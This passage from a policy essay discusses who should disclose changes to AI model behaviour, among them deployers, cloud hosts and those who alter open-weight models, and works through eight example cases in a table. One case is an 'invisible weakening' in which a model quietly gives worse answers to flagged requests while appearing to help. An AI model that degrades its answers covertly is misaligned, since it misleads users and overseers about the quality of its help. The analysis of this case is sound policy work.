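A developer can't disclose an instruction it has never seen, so the duty has to fall on whoever makes the change. That would include many small deployers, most of whose prompts are harmless. Anthropic's constitution offers a sensible minimum for them: whatever the deployer's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A bank that limits its assistant to banking wouldn't need to disclose anything further, but a shop that takes money to have its assistant promote a brand would.

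Claude can apply these rules only to instructions it receives. They don't help if a deployer uses a filter to change Claude's answers afterwards, so the law can't rely on the model's training alone.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI separately commits to further transparency when it adapts the behaviour of its own products "in significant ways," for example through system messages or because of local laws. This would help users in a country whose government demanded different answers, but the passage doesn't define "significant," and the promise doesn't extend to deployers.

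Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, make it harder to identify the responsible company. Someone who fine-tunes one on a laptop for private use has nobody to inform. A company that offers the altered model to customers can disclose the change as any other deployer can. Abraham and Bucknall leave the details to future work, but their survey of seven hosting companies shows that some disclosure is practical. Together AI stated how far it had compressed each model's weights, and Replicate gave every version a fingerprint that customers could check later. The other five hosts did neither.

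Companies that host a closed model can also change its behaviour. By default, Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. A customer who read only OpenAI's documents would not know about these filters, so Microsoft is the right company to disclose them.

### Eight cases

The table applies the five tests to eight changes and suggests who should be told what about each one. In the cases assumed here, the political instruction makes a developer's chatbot favour one party's tax policy, the emergency filter visibly blocks answers after someone finds a way to extract dangerous instructions, and the persona prompt makes a bank's assistant call itself Emma. "Disputed" marks the main disagreements between the three positions.

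| Case | Departs from spec? | Only some users or requests? | Worse while seeming to help? | Puts other interests first? | Large measured change? | User learns | Auditor sees | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone instruction | No | No | Not on purpose | Usually not | In style, yes; in quality, perhaps | Nothing at the time | Wording and test results | A log entry; wording disputed |
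| Brand preference | Shop has none | Yes, by subject | Not necessarily | Yes | On kettles, yes; overall, no | A label with the answer | Instruction and deal | That the shop promotes partner brands |
| Visible safety fallback | No | Yes | No | Disputed | On flagged requests, probably | Which model answered, and why | Trigger and error rate | The restricted subjects |
| Invisible weakening | Probably | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Overall, no; on flagged requests, unpublished | Disputed: notice now, later or never | Trigger, method and loss of quality | That it exists, and the subject |
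| Political instruction | Yes, if the spec promises objectivity | Yes, by subject | Not necessarily | Usually | On tax, yes | Disputed: a notice with the answer | Wording and any outside request | Direction of the slant; wording disputed |
| Emergency filter | No | Yes | No | Protects the public | Unknown at first | That a filter blocked the answer | A filing within a week | A summary once it is safe |
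| Watermark | No | No | Barely | Helps people identify AI text | Small but detectable | A general notice | Method and secret key | That the text has a watermark |
| Persona prompt | Usually not | No | No | Usually not | In style, yes | That Emma is an AI | The prompt, on request | Nothing further |

The three positions are closest on the watermark, the persona and the visible fallback. Supporters of public disclosure would want developers to publish the wording of the tone instruction, as Anthropic and xAI already do for some prompts. Those who would leave disclosure to developers see little benefit in recording every stylistic edit, and those who prefer confidential filing would give the wording only to the auditor.

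The three approaches differ more on the invisible weakening. Supporters of public disclosure would require the developer to tell the engineer each time it affected an answer. Under the confidential approach, an auditor would check the trigger and measure the damage, and might allow a delayed notice if an immediate one would help people evade the safeguard. A developer with full discretion could describe the weakening in a long document, as Anthropic first did, or not mention it at all.

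Customers who dislike the slant produced by the political instruction can leave only if they know about it, so a developer could not argue that they are free to leave without first telling them. A confidential filing would let an auditor compare the instruction with the company's promises, but it would not help a voter who asks about tax the week before an election. The instruction also has no legitimate purpose that a notice would defeat, unlike a safeguard against weapons research.
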